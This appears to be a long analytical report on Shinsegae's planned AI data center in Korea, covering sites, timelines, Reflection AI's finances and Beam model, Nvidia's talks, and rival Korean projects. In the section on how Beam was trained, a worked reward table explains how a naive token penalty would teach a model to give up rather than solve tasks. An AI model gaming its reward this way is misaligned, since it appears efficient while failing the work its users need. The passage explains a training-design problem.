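Such a right could lower the bill or fix the price for years, which lenders would like. On annual use of 2.19 terawatt-hours, each 10 won saved per kilowatt-hour would cut the bill by about 22 billion won. But a contract with a power plant wouldn't provide a transmission line, so unless the plant was next door, Shinsegae would still need KEPCO's network to carry the electricity and would pay to use it.

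### Near Seoul, on the east coast or in the southwest

Shinsegae knows the Seoul area best. Its existing data center is in Gimpo, most of its planned malls are nearby, and engineers and corporate customers are easier to find there. Power supply is the obvious problem, and local opposition is another. *같은 영등포구인데 한쪽은 유치, 한쪽은 반대* (송, 2026) describes a single Seoul district where people in one place want a data center and people in another are fighting one. The centers making progress are small ones beside business districts, but Shinsegae's would be large.

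A former factory would be Shinsegae's best chance of a site near Seoul, because it may already have high-capacity power lines and no close neighbors. LG Uplus got such a site in Paju by buying land and buildings from its sister company LG Display. Shinsegae has no sister company with spare factories, so it would have to buy from someone else.

On the east coast, by contrast, large coal and nuclear plants can generate more electricity than the lines toward Seoul can carry, and Gangwon province produces 213 percent of the electricity it uses. GS Group cited this abundant supply when it broke ground on an AI data center in the coastal city of Donghae on 28 November, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export* (2026). President Lee Jae Myung attended the ceremony (The Korea Herald's *Lee attends groundbreaking ceremony for major AI data center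 in Gangwon* (2026)).

That first phase will take 1.2 gigawatts, nearly five times as much as Shinsegae's whole project, and GS plans to double it. A surplus that looks large now could shrink quickly. Customers with climate targets may also object to relying on coal.

The southwest has the strongest claim to clean power. South Jeolla province produces 198 percent of the electricity it uses, partly from a large and growing number of solar farms. It has also attracted the government's 2 trillion won National AI Computing Center, according to the province's *Establishment of a performance-based mid- to long-term master plan* (2026).

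Solar power fits a data center badly, however, because GPUs run all night. Panels in Korea produce about 15 percent of their rated output on average over a year, so matching the data center's consumption would take

2,190,000 MWh / (8,760 hours × 0.15) ≈ 1,670 MW

of panels, nearly seven times the data center's own capacity. Even then the venture would sell or store a surplus at noon and buy from the grid after dark. Nuclear power from the province's Hanbit plant could cover some of the night, but only through KEPCO's network.

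| Area | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Near Seoul | Customers, staff and Shinsegae's existing business | Few projects pass the grid assessment, and residents may object |
| East coast | Power plants with output to spare | GS is taking much of it, and a good deal of it comes from coal |
| Southwest | Renewable power and strong official support | Solar output stops at night, and specialist staff are scarce |

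Distance from Seoul would add too little delay to matter for most uses. Samil PwC counts slower responses as a drawback of remote sites, but light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond. Even if the cable to the far southwest were 500 kilometers long, the round trip would take only 5 milliseconds, while a language model often takes several seconds to write a reply. The delay would matter for a few uses, such as controlling machines, but not for a bank's document search. Hiring engineers willing to live far from the capital is probably a harder problem than the delay.

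A fourth possibility, the west coast in South Chungcheong province, just south of the Seoul area, may suit Shinsegae better than any of these. The province produces 214 percent of the electricity it uses. NFD Korea's 300-megawatt project in Dangjin already had construction permits and a power agreement with KEPCO by June 2026, according to Baxtel. That project is close to Shinsegae's in size, so a developer can get this much power without going to the far end of the country, but KEPCO may not have another 250 megawatts to offer nearby.

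### When a first phase could open

The partners have published no opening date. Completed projects suggest that even much smaller data centers take several years to go from agreement to opening. The Pacific Sunny data center in Yongin was completed in 2025, about three years after the main contract was awarded in March 2022 (LG, 2022), and the developer had found the land before that. Hyosung, an industrial group, and its Singaporean partner opened a 30-megawatt center in Seoul in June 2026, five years after they began working together (Lee, 2026, *Hyosung launches hyperscale AI data center in Seoul*).

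Projects now under way show the separate steps more clearly. Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, signed an agreement with local authorities in January 2026 for a 60-megawatt center in Gumi, in the southeast. *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi* (Nam, 2026) reported that the city approved the project in late August, work had begun by early November, and the company expects to finish by the end of 2028. Preparation therefore took about ten months, and construction is expected to take about 26, on a former Samsung factory site that the company already owned.

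SK Group and Amazon Web Services planned to break ground on their Ulsan data center in August 2025 and start operating it about two years later, in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea’s largest AI data center*. KT Cloud started building a 50-megawatt center on its own land in Ansan in October 2026 and expects to finish in 2029. Construction therefore takes two to three years or slightly more, and larger centers don't take much longer because builders can work on several halls at once.

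The table applies these times to a first phase of Shinsegae's data center. The dates for securing a site are assumptions, and so are the shortest and longest times for power and permits.

| Case | Site secured | Power and permits | Construction | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site that already has enough power | January 2027 | 6 months | 24 months | July 2029 |
| Same pace as Gumi | April 2027 | 10 months | 26 months | April 2030 |
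| Queue for the grid and slow building | July 2027 | 18 months | 36 months | January 2032 |

The middle case is reasonable, so a first phase will most likely open around 2030. That may be slightly optimistic, because Samsung SDS needed less power and already had its land. Baxtel's date of 2028 looks very unlikely. Even if the partners bought a site this month and started construction at once, a two-year build would last until December 2028, and that allows no time for the grid assessment or permits.

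Each month without a site pushes all these dates back by about a month. Shinsegae could save some time by ordering transformers before it has every permit, but it would be left with expensive equipment if the project failed. Renting space in another company's data center and installing a few thousand GPUs there would be a faster way to start. On the power assumptions used earlier, 4,000 GPUs would need only about 10 megawatts. The venture could then sign up its first customers and learn how to run the machines while KEPCO considered the main site.

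## Reflection AI's first model and its talks with Nvidia

Shinsegae is relying on Reflection AI for the data center's GPUs and models, and probably for much of its operation. When the two companies signed the memorandum in March 2026, Reflection AI had never released a model of its own. Its earlier product, an agent named Asimov, ran on other companies' models, according to the forecasting service FutureSearch. In January, Ioannis Antonoglou said in an interview for Heath's *Inside Reflection* (2026) that the company hoped to release the world's most powerful open-weight model later that year.

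Reflection AI released its first model, Beam, in October. That month, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy the company or invest more in it.

### Funding and valuation

Misha Laskin and Antonoglou spent the company's first year building coding agents out of public view. Over the next year, investors raised the company's valuation about 46-fold, although it still had no model to show them.

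| Date | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $130 million in two early rounds | about $545 million |
| October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| March to April 2026 | about $2.5 billion | $25 billion before the new money |

According to Riley (2026), Nvidia led Reflection AI's October 2025 funding round (*Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*). A month earlier, the company had been seeking only about $1 billion, at a valuation of up to $5.5 billion (DealStreetAsia, *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes up to $5.5b valuation*).

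The *Wall Street Journal* reported talks on the latest round nine days after the signing with Shinsegae (Khanna, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $25 billion valuation, WSJ reports*). There is no evidence that the partners timed their announcement with investors in mind, though a large Korean project was useful to show them. Accounts differ on whether the round was complete by April, when Laskin discussed it on CNBC. Riley reports that it had closed, while Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026) describes the company as still raising the money. FutureSearch counts the round as complete and puts the total raised since 2024 at about $4.6 billion.

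Nvidia has invested $800 million in Reflection AI in all, but its percentage stake is not public. If it had spent the whole amount in October 2025, and the $8 billion valuation included the new money, it would have bought 10 percent of the company. The next round would have diluted that to about 9 percent. If it had spent everything in the latest round, it would own about 3 percent. Nvidia's stake is probably between 3 and 9 percent, unless it bought many shares cheaply before October 2025.

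The $25 billion valuation rests almost entirely on expectations. FutureSearch forecasts annualized revenue of $60 million at the end of 2027, with a range of $5 million to $380 million. It lists the Shinsegae data center and agreements with American government agencies among the deals that could bring in more revenue, but describes them as "All memoranda, none priced."

### Rented computing power

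In June 2026 Reflection AI agreed to rent Nvidia GB300 GPUs from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also sells AI computing power. The GPUs are at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. Reflection AI pays $150 million a month, and the contract runs from 1 July 2026 through 2029:

$150 million × 42 months = $6.3 billion.

That is the most the contract could cost. According to FutureSearch, either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment may be only about $450 million. In July the cloud provider Nebius agreed to supply Reflection with another $1 billion of capacity on Nvidia's newest chips (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius*).

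Reflection AI pays SpaceX about $1.8 billion a year in rent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *SpaceX inks data center deal with startup Reflection AI*. All the money Reflection AI has raised would cover that rent for about two and a half years, with nothing left for salaries or Nebius. This limits what the company could put into the joint venture. In the financing example above, each partner contributed 1.5 trillion won, or about $1.1 billion, which is about seven months' rent. Reflection AI might offer software and engineering instead of cash, but Shinsegae would have to agree on what they were worth.

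Reflection AI's two contracts cover machines that belong to SpaceX and Nebius, and neither secures GPUs for Korea. Reflection AI signed both after March, when Shinsegae said its partner had already secured GPUs.

Reflection AI has no known record of building or running a data center of any size. Its largest reported training run used 10,500 GPUs. At the power per GPU assumed earlier, those would need about 27 megawatts, roughly a ninth of the 250 megawatts planned in Korea. The company says it trained Beam with almost no downtime (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). That is useful experience in keeping thousands of GPUs running, but the landlord handled the building, power and cooling. A training run is also one job for one team, whereas an AI cloud has to keep many customers' work separate and bill each of them.

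### How Beam works

Reflection AI previewed Beam on 5 October and released its weights on 16 October. Beam is a *mixture-of-experts* model that has 501 billion parameters but uses 23 billion of them for each token, which is a word or a piece of one.

In a model of this kind, many of the layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The router and the experts improve together during training, so each expert comes to handle some kinds of tokens better than others, though these kinds are rarely as neat as law or medicine.

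This saves a great deal of arithmetic. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so Beam needs about

2 × 23 billion = 46 billion operations,

compared with about 1,000 billion if it used every parameter. It doesn't save memory, because the router may call on any expert and the server has to hold them all. Reflection AI also released smaller versions that store each parameter less precisely. A version with one byte per parameter would take about 500 gigabytes, half as much as in the earlier estimate, with some loss of quality.

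Reflection AI also trained Beam to use fewer tokens. Models like Beam write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and every token takes computing time. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and earns a reward for success. Reflection AI subtracted a penalty from the reward when Beam used unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou told Marshall that with a naive penalty, a model "will just learn to not solve the task."

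An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a solved task earns 1 point, each 1,000 tokens used deducts 0.02 points, and an attempt uses 20,000 tokens, which deducts 0.4 points.

| Model's behavior | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Gives up at once | 0 |
| Tries, and succeeds 30% of the time | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |
| Tries, and succeeds 80% of the time | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Succeeds 80% of the time with half the tokens | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

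A weak model scores best by giving up, but once it can solve most tasks, it scores better by trying, and better still by keeping its attempts short. Reflection AI therefore gave Beam a lot of practice, with more than 100 million attempts over four weeks on the 10,500 GPUs. This took more computing than Beam's initial training on 23.8 trillion tokens, which used 6,144 GPUs for just under four weeks.

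Together the two stages took about 11 million GPU-hours. A first phase in Korea with 19,000 GPUs could supply that in about 25 days if it did nothing else. Korean engineers who wanted to train a successor to Beam would have enough GPUs long before the site reached 250 megawatts. The estimate leaves out failed experiments, and the engineers would also need good data and a lot of experience.

A model that uses fewer tokens can be cheaper even if each token costs more. In Marshall's example, a model priced at $1 per million tokens that needs 30,000 to fix a bug costs 3 cents, while one priced at $2 that needs only 10,000 costs 2 cents. Low costs would attract customers to the Korean venture, but each task would occupy a GPU for less time, so the venture would need more tasks to keep its GPUs busy.

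### Test results

| Test | Who ran it | Beam | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks on a command line | Reflection AI | 80.1 | Kimi K3: 88.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | Reflection AI | 80.9 | Inkling: 77.6 |
| Intelligence Index, older version | Artificial Analysis | 30 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro: 46 |
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | Artificial Analysis | 17.7 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46.5 |

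Kimi and MiMo are Chinese models, and Inkling is from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. The Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score. The independent tester Artificial Analysis made the index harder in version 5, so Beam's lower score on that version does not mean the model got worse. FutureSearch relayed the version 5 scores.

Reflection AI compared Beam most closely with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Reflection AI says Beam is competitive with GLM-5.2 on coding and agent tasks and matches it on advanced reasoning with a quarter to a third of the computing. Constantin noted that Reflection AI described the computing figure as an approximate comparison, not a measurement. Z.ai had already replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 in August, according to Forlini.

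Meta released a larger American rival, Muse Spark Open, the day before Beam's weights came out. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token, so each token takes about 1.8 times as much computing as one from Beam. By their developers' own scores, neither model matches the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Meta has not published how many tokens its model needs for a task, so it isn't yet clear which is cheaper to use.

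Meta's license for Muse Spark Open requires a business with revenue above $20 million to negotiate its own deal before offering the model as a paid service, according to Marshall. That would apply to an AI cloud of the size Shinsegae wants. Beam's license, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, so the joint venture could offer Beam without paying Reflection AI for it, but so could Naver or any other Korean cloud company.

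Outside tests support the claim about Beam's efficiency better than the one about its ability. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks Beam third for shortest time per task, behind two OpenAI models set to low effort. Time per task depends on server speed as well as token count, but Artificial Analysis also said early signs suggested that Beam uses unusually few tokens for a model of its ability. Beam looks like a fast, token-efficient model for routine work that is well behind the best open-weight models on hard tasks. A customer with harder tasks could run a stronger model on the same GPUs if it were willing to use a Chinese one.

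The scores reported at Beam's launch cover coding, reasoning and agent tasks but not Korean, so little is known about how well it handles the language. Its token savings might also be smaller in Korean, because many models use more tokens for Korean text than for English text with the same meaning. Shinsegae could check both points cheaply by running Beam on a single server with E-mart's documents and customer questions. If the results were poor, its engineers could adapt the model with the training recipes that Reflection AI released alongside the weights.

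Beam will probably be obsolete by the time a Korean data center opens, most likely around 2030. Reflection AI presented it as a quick preview, and according to FutureSearch, the technology publication The Information has reported that a larger version is due in early 2027. FutureSearch gives Reflection AI an 8 percent chance of leading the open-weight ranking at any time before 2028. Shinsegae has more reason to care whether Reflection AI will still be developing models in 2030, which may depend on Nvidia.

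### The talks with Nvidia

The *Financial Times* reported on 10 October that Nvidia was discussing with Reflection AI whether to buy the company outright, raise its stake or supply more chips. Nvidia could also make an "acqui-hire", hiring the staff and licensing the technology without buying the company, which would probably avoid a long regulatory review. Bloomberg's source mentioned only more investment or computing power and said the two sides had not agreed on terms, according to *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026). Reflection AI declined to comment.

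The *Financial Times* said an agreement could come within weeks, but neither company appears to have announced one by early December. *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal* (Mark, 2026), a blog post from 30 November, still described the talks as early-stage, but it relies on the October reports and so is weak evidence that the talks were continuing. FutureSearch mentions "advanced talks", but seems to have taken the phrase from a headline.

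Nvidia has made deals of both kinds. In December 2025 it licensed technology from the chip designer Groq, reportedly for $20 billion, and hired Groq's chief executive and other senior managers. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, for $12.9 billion. The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust review. This could make Nvidia more cautious about using that structure again, though the Trump administration wants Reflection AI to compete with cheap Chinese models.

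### What each outcome would mean for Shinsegae

| Outcome | GPUs | Models | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia invests more or supplies chips | Probably easier to get | Reflection AI continues | Little change |
| Nvidia buys the company | Nvidia decides directly | May continue under Nvidia's name | Nvidia's engineers could help |
| Nvidia hires the staff and licenses the technology | Shinsegae may need to buy its own | Beam remains, successors doubtful | Most of the expertise leaves |
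| No deal | As uncertain as now | Depend on new funding | Little change |

More investment would suit Shinsegae best, because Reflection AI would stay independent and have more money for the joint venture. But Nvidia would not necessarily favor the project, since it is also investing $1 billion in Naver, more than it has put into Reflection AI. Naver met the last condition for that investment in October by signing a $9 billion infrastructure contract with Brookfield, according to *네이버, 브룩필드와 90억달러 AI 인프라 계약…AI 팩토리 본격 추진* (변, 2026). Reflection AI might also use any extra GPUs to train its next model in the United States.

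If Nvidia bought Reflection AI, it would be both the supplier of the GPUs and Shinsegae's partner, but it would have less reason to overcharge than it does now. Suppose Shinsegae and Reflection AI each own half of the venture and Nvidia raises its price by 100 won. With 9 percent of Reflection AI, Nvidia would lose 4.5 won through its shares and come out 95.5 won ahead. If it owned all of Reflection AI, it would come out only 50 won ahead.

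The larger risk in a purchase is that Nvidia might not want the project. The memorandum probably doesn't oblige Reflection AI to build anything, and a new owner could move the company's engineers to other work. A regulatory review could also last months, and Reflection AI might avoid large new commitments during that time.

An acqui-hire would be the worst outcome for Shinsegae. Groq kept running its cloud business after its deal with Nvidia, but Reflection AI has no comparable business and rents its computing power. Shinsegae could be left with a partner that still existed but had few engineers. PAV might receive some money for its shares, but that would do little to help build a data center.

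Shinsegae could still go ahead without Reflection AI. Beam's license would let it keep using the model, and it could add others, such as Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron, which Forlini found to be the most used American open model on the service OpenRouter in October. Shinsegae would have to buy GPUs from Nvidia or a server maker and hire an experienced operator. GPU suppliers and operators would take it more seriously if it already had land and a power contract.

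If the talks fail, Reflection AI will soon need another source of money, given what it pays SpaceX. It could cut costs by using the 90-day exit, but it would then have fewer GPUs to train its next model.

Shinsegae can protect itself in the joint venture contract. These contracts often include a change-of-control clause, which lets one partner leave or buy the other's shares if the other gets a new owner. An ordinary clause would cover a purchase by Nvidia but might not cover an acqui-hire, because Reflection AI's shareholders would stay the same. Shinsegae would also need the right to leave if named engineers departed or the technical team fell below an agreed size. It has the most bargaining power now, before it has spent money on a site.

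## AI data centers of other Korean groups

At least five other Korean groups have opened, begun or planned an AI data center, and all five have a site. The table lists their projects and Shinsegae's in order of announcement. Hyosung's date is the year it formed its partnership.

| Group (announced) | Partner | Site | Power | Reported investment | Stage in early December 2026 | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
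| Hyosung (2021) | STT GDC | Seoul | 30 MW | Not published | Open | June 2026 |
| SK (June 2025) | Amazon Web Services | Ulsan | 103 MW, with a plan for 1 GW | 7 trillion won | Under construction | From late 2027 |
| Samsung SDS (January 2026) | None named | Gumi | 60 MW, expandable to 120 MW | 427.3 billion won | Under construction | After completion at the end of 2028 |
| Shinsegae (March 2026) | Reflection AI | Not announced | 250 MW | 10 trillion won or more (press estimate) | Memorandum of understanding | No date |
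| Naver (June 2026) | Nvidia and Brookfield | Sejong | 55 MW, rising to 200 MW | $10 billion | Contract with Brookfield signed in October 2026 | 200 MW by 2028 |
| GS (June 2026) | Several suppliers | Donghae | 1.2 GW, rising to 2.4 GW | 15 trillion won for the first phase | First 100 MW under construction | From 2028 |

### The five projects

Hyosung makes transformers and other power equipment. Its joint venture with the Singaporean operator ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC) opened a center in Seoul's Geumcheon District on 16 June. Lee reported that the company counts the location among the center's biggest advantages because large power connections have become hard to get in Seoul.

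SK Group is building its AI data center in Ulsan, an industrial city in the southeast, for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. SK Group (2025) announced a 15-year partnership in which SK leads construction and AWS provides the cloud services. AWS is investing $4 billion of the total 7 trillion won ($5.1 billion), according to Jie (2025), in *SK Group teams up with AWS*. SK therefore has to raise only about a fifth of the money, and its main investor will also use the center.

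Work on SK's AI data center in Ulsan began in August 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for 'SK AI Data Center Ulsan'*. IEEE ComSoc reported that the first 40 megawatts were then scheduled to be finished in November 2027 and all 103 in February 2029.

SK has since decided to make the site much larger. In September 2026 its chairman, Chey Tae-won, said, "Ulsan has almost come all the way to 900 megawatts" (Lee (2026), in *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). The Korea Times' *SK chairman calls for sustainable AI biz model amid investment boom* (2026) took this to mean capacity already under construction, but 김 (2026), in *최태원 "울산 AI데이터센터 900MW 확대 상당히 진척…곧 발표 가능*, described it as a planned addition. The second reading fits better because SK was still negotiating with technology companies, and adding 900 megawatts to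 the original 100 would give the gigawatt it had announced in July.

Samsung SDS will run its own GPUs at Gumi and rent space to customers who bring theirs. It expects Samsung's manufacturers to use the center to train AI for industrial robots, according to Nam. Naver is expanding a data center it already operates and eventually wants a gigawatt of capacity in total. As of July, Brookfield had signed only a nonbinding term sheet to provide up to $9 billion, according to NVIDIA. 변 reported that Naver signed a $9 billion contract with Brookfield in October.

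GS Group, which refines oil, generates electricity and constructs buildings, has by far the largest project. Its first phase is 700 megawatts on about 26 hectares of an industrial complex in Donghae, plus 500 megawatts on additional land, according to *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도⋯허태수 "글로벌 허브 도약 출발점"* (장, 2026). So far GS has started work on only a 100-megawatt block, the part that has its building and power permits (*GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center*, Voltgrid News, 2026).

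GS expects to finish that block in the second quarter of 2028 and the rest of the first phase in 2029. In September it planned to complete all 1.2 gigawatts in 2028 (김, 2026, *정유·발전 넘어 AI로···GS, 15조 데이터센터 승부수*). The target for the full phase slipped by a year in less than three months.

### The government's part

On 29 June 2026, President Lee Jae Myung announced three national projects covering semiconductors, AI in robots and other machines, and AI data centers. The data center project calls for investing about 550 trillion won in 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029. Another 10 gigawatts would follow by 2035, bringing the total investment to about 1,000 trillion won.

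The national targets exactly match the combined plans of SK, GS and Naver listed in *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'* (Han, 2026). SK plans 5 gigawatts in its first stage, GS 2.4 and Naver 1, for a total of 8.4. SK's second stage accounts for the other 10. The targets do not include Shinsegae's 250 megawatts.

This could put Shinsegae at a disadvantage with officials. The president's chief of staff promised a task force for each regional project, according to The Korea Times, and Shinsegae has no such project. It might still benefit from the government's more general plans to publish which high-voltage substations have spare capacity, speed up grid assessments outside the Seoul area and create a special electricity tariff for AI data centers.

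On 20 November the science ministry also proposed exempting data centers of up to 50 megawatts outside the Seoul area from the grid assessment, Voltgrid News reported. A small first phase might qualify, unless officials counted the full 250 megawatts.

*Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026) reports that the government also wants these data centers to prioritize Korean AI chips and software. Korean chip designers include FuriosaAI and Rebellions. Shinsegae has announced only Nvidia GPUs, so it would have to change its plan to meet the government's preference.

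The National AI Computing Center is a separate project in Haenam, in the far southwest. A consortium led by Samsung SDS owns most of it, and the state is also a shareholder. According to Digital Today, the government is investing 116 billion won and the consortium 284 billion, and their joint company will raise the rest of the 2.5 trillion won needed for a center with 15,000 AI chips by 2028. Construction began on 3 August. The center should offer partial service in 2027 on computers Samsung SDS already owns (MLex's *Construction begins on South Korea's national AI computing center* (2026)).

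The government is also buying GPUs for other sites. In July 2025 it announced the purchase of 13,000 for about 1.46 trillion won, to go to Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, according to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). That October, Nvidia announced that Korea would add more than 260,000 of its GPUs, including over 50,000 for the government's program, over 50,000 for Samsung Electronics, and others for SK (NVIDIA, 2025).

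The 260,000 GPUs would need about 680 megawatts at the power per GPU assumed earlier. Reflection AI proposed its partnership to Shinsegae two months after Nvidia's announcement, so the GPUs for their data center would presumably have to be in addition to those 260,000.

### Investment per megawatt

The reported investments range from 7 billion to 70 billion won per megawatt, mainly because some of them leave out the GPUs.

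GS's figures of 15 trillion won for the first phase and 30 trillion for both phases cover only the facilities. GPUs, memory and other equipment would raise the total to as much as 120 trillion, according to 장. At that total, equipment would make up three-quarters of the cost.

The 427.3 billion won for Gumi has no published breakdown, but it can't include a full set of GPUs. Under the earlier assumptions, 60 megawatts would power about 23,000 GPUs, which would cost 1.6 trillion won, nearly four times the whole investment. The money probably pays for the building, its electrical equipment and perhaps a few GPUs. Samsung SDS already owned the land, which also keeps the figure low.

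The 7 trillion won for the Ulsan data center must include most of the GPUs, because the building and plant for 103 megawatts would cost only 1.3 trillion won at GS's facility cost per megawatt. The same reasoning applies to Naver's $10 billion, especially as Naver is extending an existing site.

| Project | What the figure probably covers | Investment | Power | Won per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
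| Gumi | Building and plant | 427.3 billion won | 60 MW | 7 billion |
| Donghae, first phase | Facilities without GPUs | 15 trillion won | 1.2 GW | 12.5 billion |
| Shinsegae | Everything, if the press estimate is right | 10 trillion won | 250 MW | 40 billion |
| Donghae, both phases | Everything | up to 120 trillion won | 2.4 GW | 50 billion |
| National project to 2029 | Everything | 550 trillion won | 8.4 GW | 65 billion |
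| Ulsan, original plan | Everything | 7 trillion won | 103 MW | 68 billion |
| Sejong | Mostly equipment | $10 billion | 200 MW | 70 billion |

Sejong's figure is based on an exchange rate of 1,400 won to the dollar and on the $10 billion paying for all 200 megawatts. If the money pays only for the 145 megawatts added in July, the cost is 97 billion won per megawatt.

The national total also appears to include GPUs. SK Telecom estimates that a 1-gigawatt AI data center could cost 70 trillion won (w.media's *SK Telecom plans 15 GW AI data center expansion across South Korea* (2026)). At that rate, SK's 5 gigawatts would cost 350 trillion won, and GS's project would bring the sum to 470 trillion. That leaves 80 trillion of the 550 trillion national total for Naver's gigawatt, which is close to SK Telecom's estimate. The national figure is therefore probably based on the companies' own estimates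 and isn't independent evidence.

These comparisons are rough because the companies may measure power differently. According to Voltgrid News, GS's data center company says its figures are planning values and does not define them as either power from the grid or power for the computers.

Even so, 10 trillion won looks low for Shinsegae's data center. At 50 to 70 billion won per megawatt, it would cost 12.5 to 17.5 trillion. GPU prices also suggest a higher total. The government's purchase works out at 112 million won per GPU, though that may include servers and networking. If 1.3 trillion won of the Ulsan investment pays for facilities, the remaining 5.7 trillion comes to 95 million for each of the 60,000 GPUs planned there. Both are higher than the 70 million used to calculate Shinsegae's costs above. At 95 to 112 million won each, 96,000 GPUs plus the same 3.75 trillion for the building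 and plant would cost about 13 to 14.5 trillion won.

GS expects construction to cost 12.5 billion won per megawatt, less than the 15 billion assumed for Shinsegae, though a very large site should be cheaper to build per megawatt.

GS's financing could also be a model for Shinsegae. GS plans to provide 20 percent of the 15 trillion won from its own capital and raise the rest through project finance. If Shinsegae built only the facilities, at the same cost as GS, and let tenants bring the GPUs, it would need 3.1 trillion won, including about 625 billion won in equity. The equity would be nearly twice E-mart's 2025 operating profit, but much more manageable than a share of 13 trillion won.

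### What each group brings

SK has the widest range of businesses relevant to AI data centers. SK Gas has a liquefied natural gas power plant near SK's data center site in Ulsan, and the cold from the stored gas can help cool the computers. SK Telecom sells data center services, SK Ecoplant does construction, and SK hynix makes memory chips. SK's partner AWS will bring its own cloud customers.

GS is strong in power and construction but has less experience with computing. It has signed agreements with the electrical equipment maker LS Electric, the steelmaker POSCO, the telecom company LG Uplus and Honeywell Technologies for equipment, design and operation. It hasn't named a tenant or a GPU supplier, which is a serious gap in a project of this size. Shinsegae also lacks customers, but it has Reflection AI to supply GPUs.

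Naver already has a cloud business and engineers who run a large data center. It also develops its own Korean models, but Nvidia says Naver now plans to base them on Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra. That would give an agency that wants to avoid depending on an American model less reason to choose Naver over Shinsegae and Reflection AI. Samsung SDS has built and run data centers for 30 years, and Samsung's factories are likely customers.

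Shinsegae has a small IT company, experience in property development, and its own shops as customers. These are useful, but other Korean groups have them too, and GS also has a retail business. Shinsegae has no power plant, telecom network or large cloud business. Reflection AI's access to GPUs would be Shinsegae's main advantage if it led to firm deliveries.

Hyosung is the closest precedent for Shinsegae. It was also a newcomer that formed a joint venture with a foreign technology company. But its partner, STT GDC, was an experienced data center operator, Hyosung made much of the electrical equipment itself, and the project started with 30 megawatts. Even with those advantages, the project took five years.

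Shinsegae can buy some of the expertise and equipment it lacks. LG Uplus could advise both Shinsegae and GS, and Hyosung Heavy Industries sells transformers to other developers. But Shinsegae would have to compete for these suppliers. For example, SK Telecom has signed an agreement with Hyosung to secure equipment for 345-kilovolt substations (Telecompaper's *SK Telecom and Hyosung Heavy Industries partner on GW-scale AI data centres*).

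### Donghae and the claim to be the largest

The March claim that Shinsegae's data center would be far larger than any other built or planned in Korea is now out of date. GS's full project would be nearly ten times as large as Shinsegae's, and the expanded Ulsan center would be four times as large. The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026) predicts that GS's project will become one of the largest in Asia.

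GS has started on only 100 megawatts, and SK is building 103 under its original plan with AWS. If both companies stopped there and Shinsegae built all 250 megawatts, its data center would be larger than either of theirs. But GS and SK have land, permits and construction crews, so they are much more likely than Shinsegae to reach 250 megawatts first.

### Whether customers will fill the capacity

Some large customers have already committed. AWS is paying for most of the original Ulsan center under its 15-year partnership. The cloud business of KT, a telecom company, has taken all 60 megawatts of Keppel's data center in Ansan, near Seoul, according to Voltgrid News. SK's talks about another 900 megawatts are weaker evidence of demand than a contract, but they suggest that other technology companies are interested.

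But a good deal of evidence suggests that demand is weak. The analysis cited earlier found that only about 12 percent of announced capacity had identified demand. The government's first two calls for companies to build the National AI Computing Center failed, and only one consortium applied to the third (The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium to Build "National AI Computing Center" in Haenam*). Companies may have disliked the terms rather than doubted the demand, but the government was offering to share the cost.

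SK chairman Chey, who is planning more AI data center capacity than anyone else in Korea, also has doubts. In September he said he feared that huge investments would bring little return, and he warned that a bubble could form.

A calculation shows how much customers would have to spend. At the power per GPU assumed earlier, 8.4 gigawatts would run about 3.2 million GPUs. If customers rented them 70 percent of the time at $2 an hour, they would pay

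3.2 million × 8,760 hours × 0.7 × $2 ≈ $39 billion a year,

or about 55 trillion won. That is more than four times Naver's revenue in 2025 and roughly 1 million won for every person in South Korea. It is also only a tenth of the planned 550 trillion won, before any spending on electricity or staff. Investors in these projects must therefore expect to earn more per GPU than $2 an hour, or to build less than they have announced.

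Korean customers are unlikely to spend that much by 2029, so the full plan depends on foreign ones. SK Telecom wants to produce AI output in Korea and sell it abroad, according to *SK텔레콤, 해외 5GW AIDC 추가 확보 나선다…아시아 AI 인프라 허브로* (박, 2026). This is technically feasible because most users of a language model wouldn't notice the extra distance. But foreign customers can also rent GPUs closer to home or wherever power is cheapest. SK Telecom plans 5 gigawatts overseas besides its 15 in Korea, which suggests it doesn't expect to serve every market from home.

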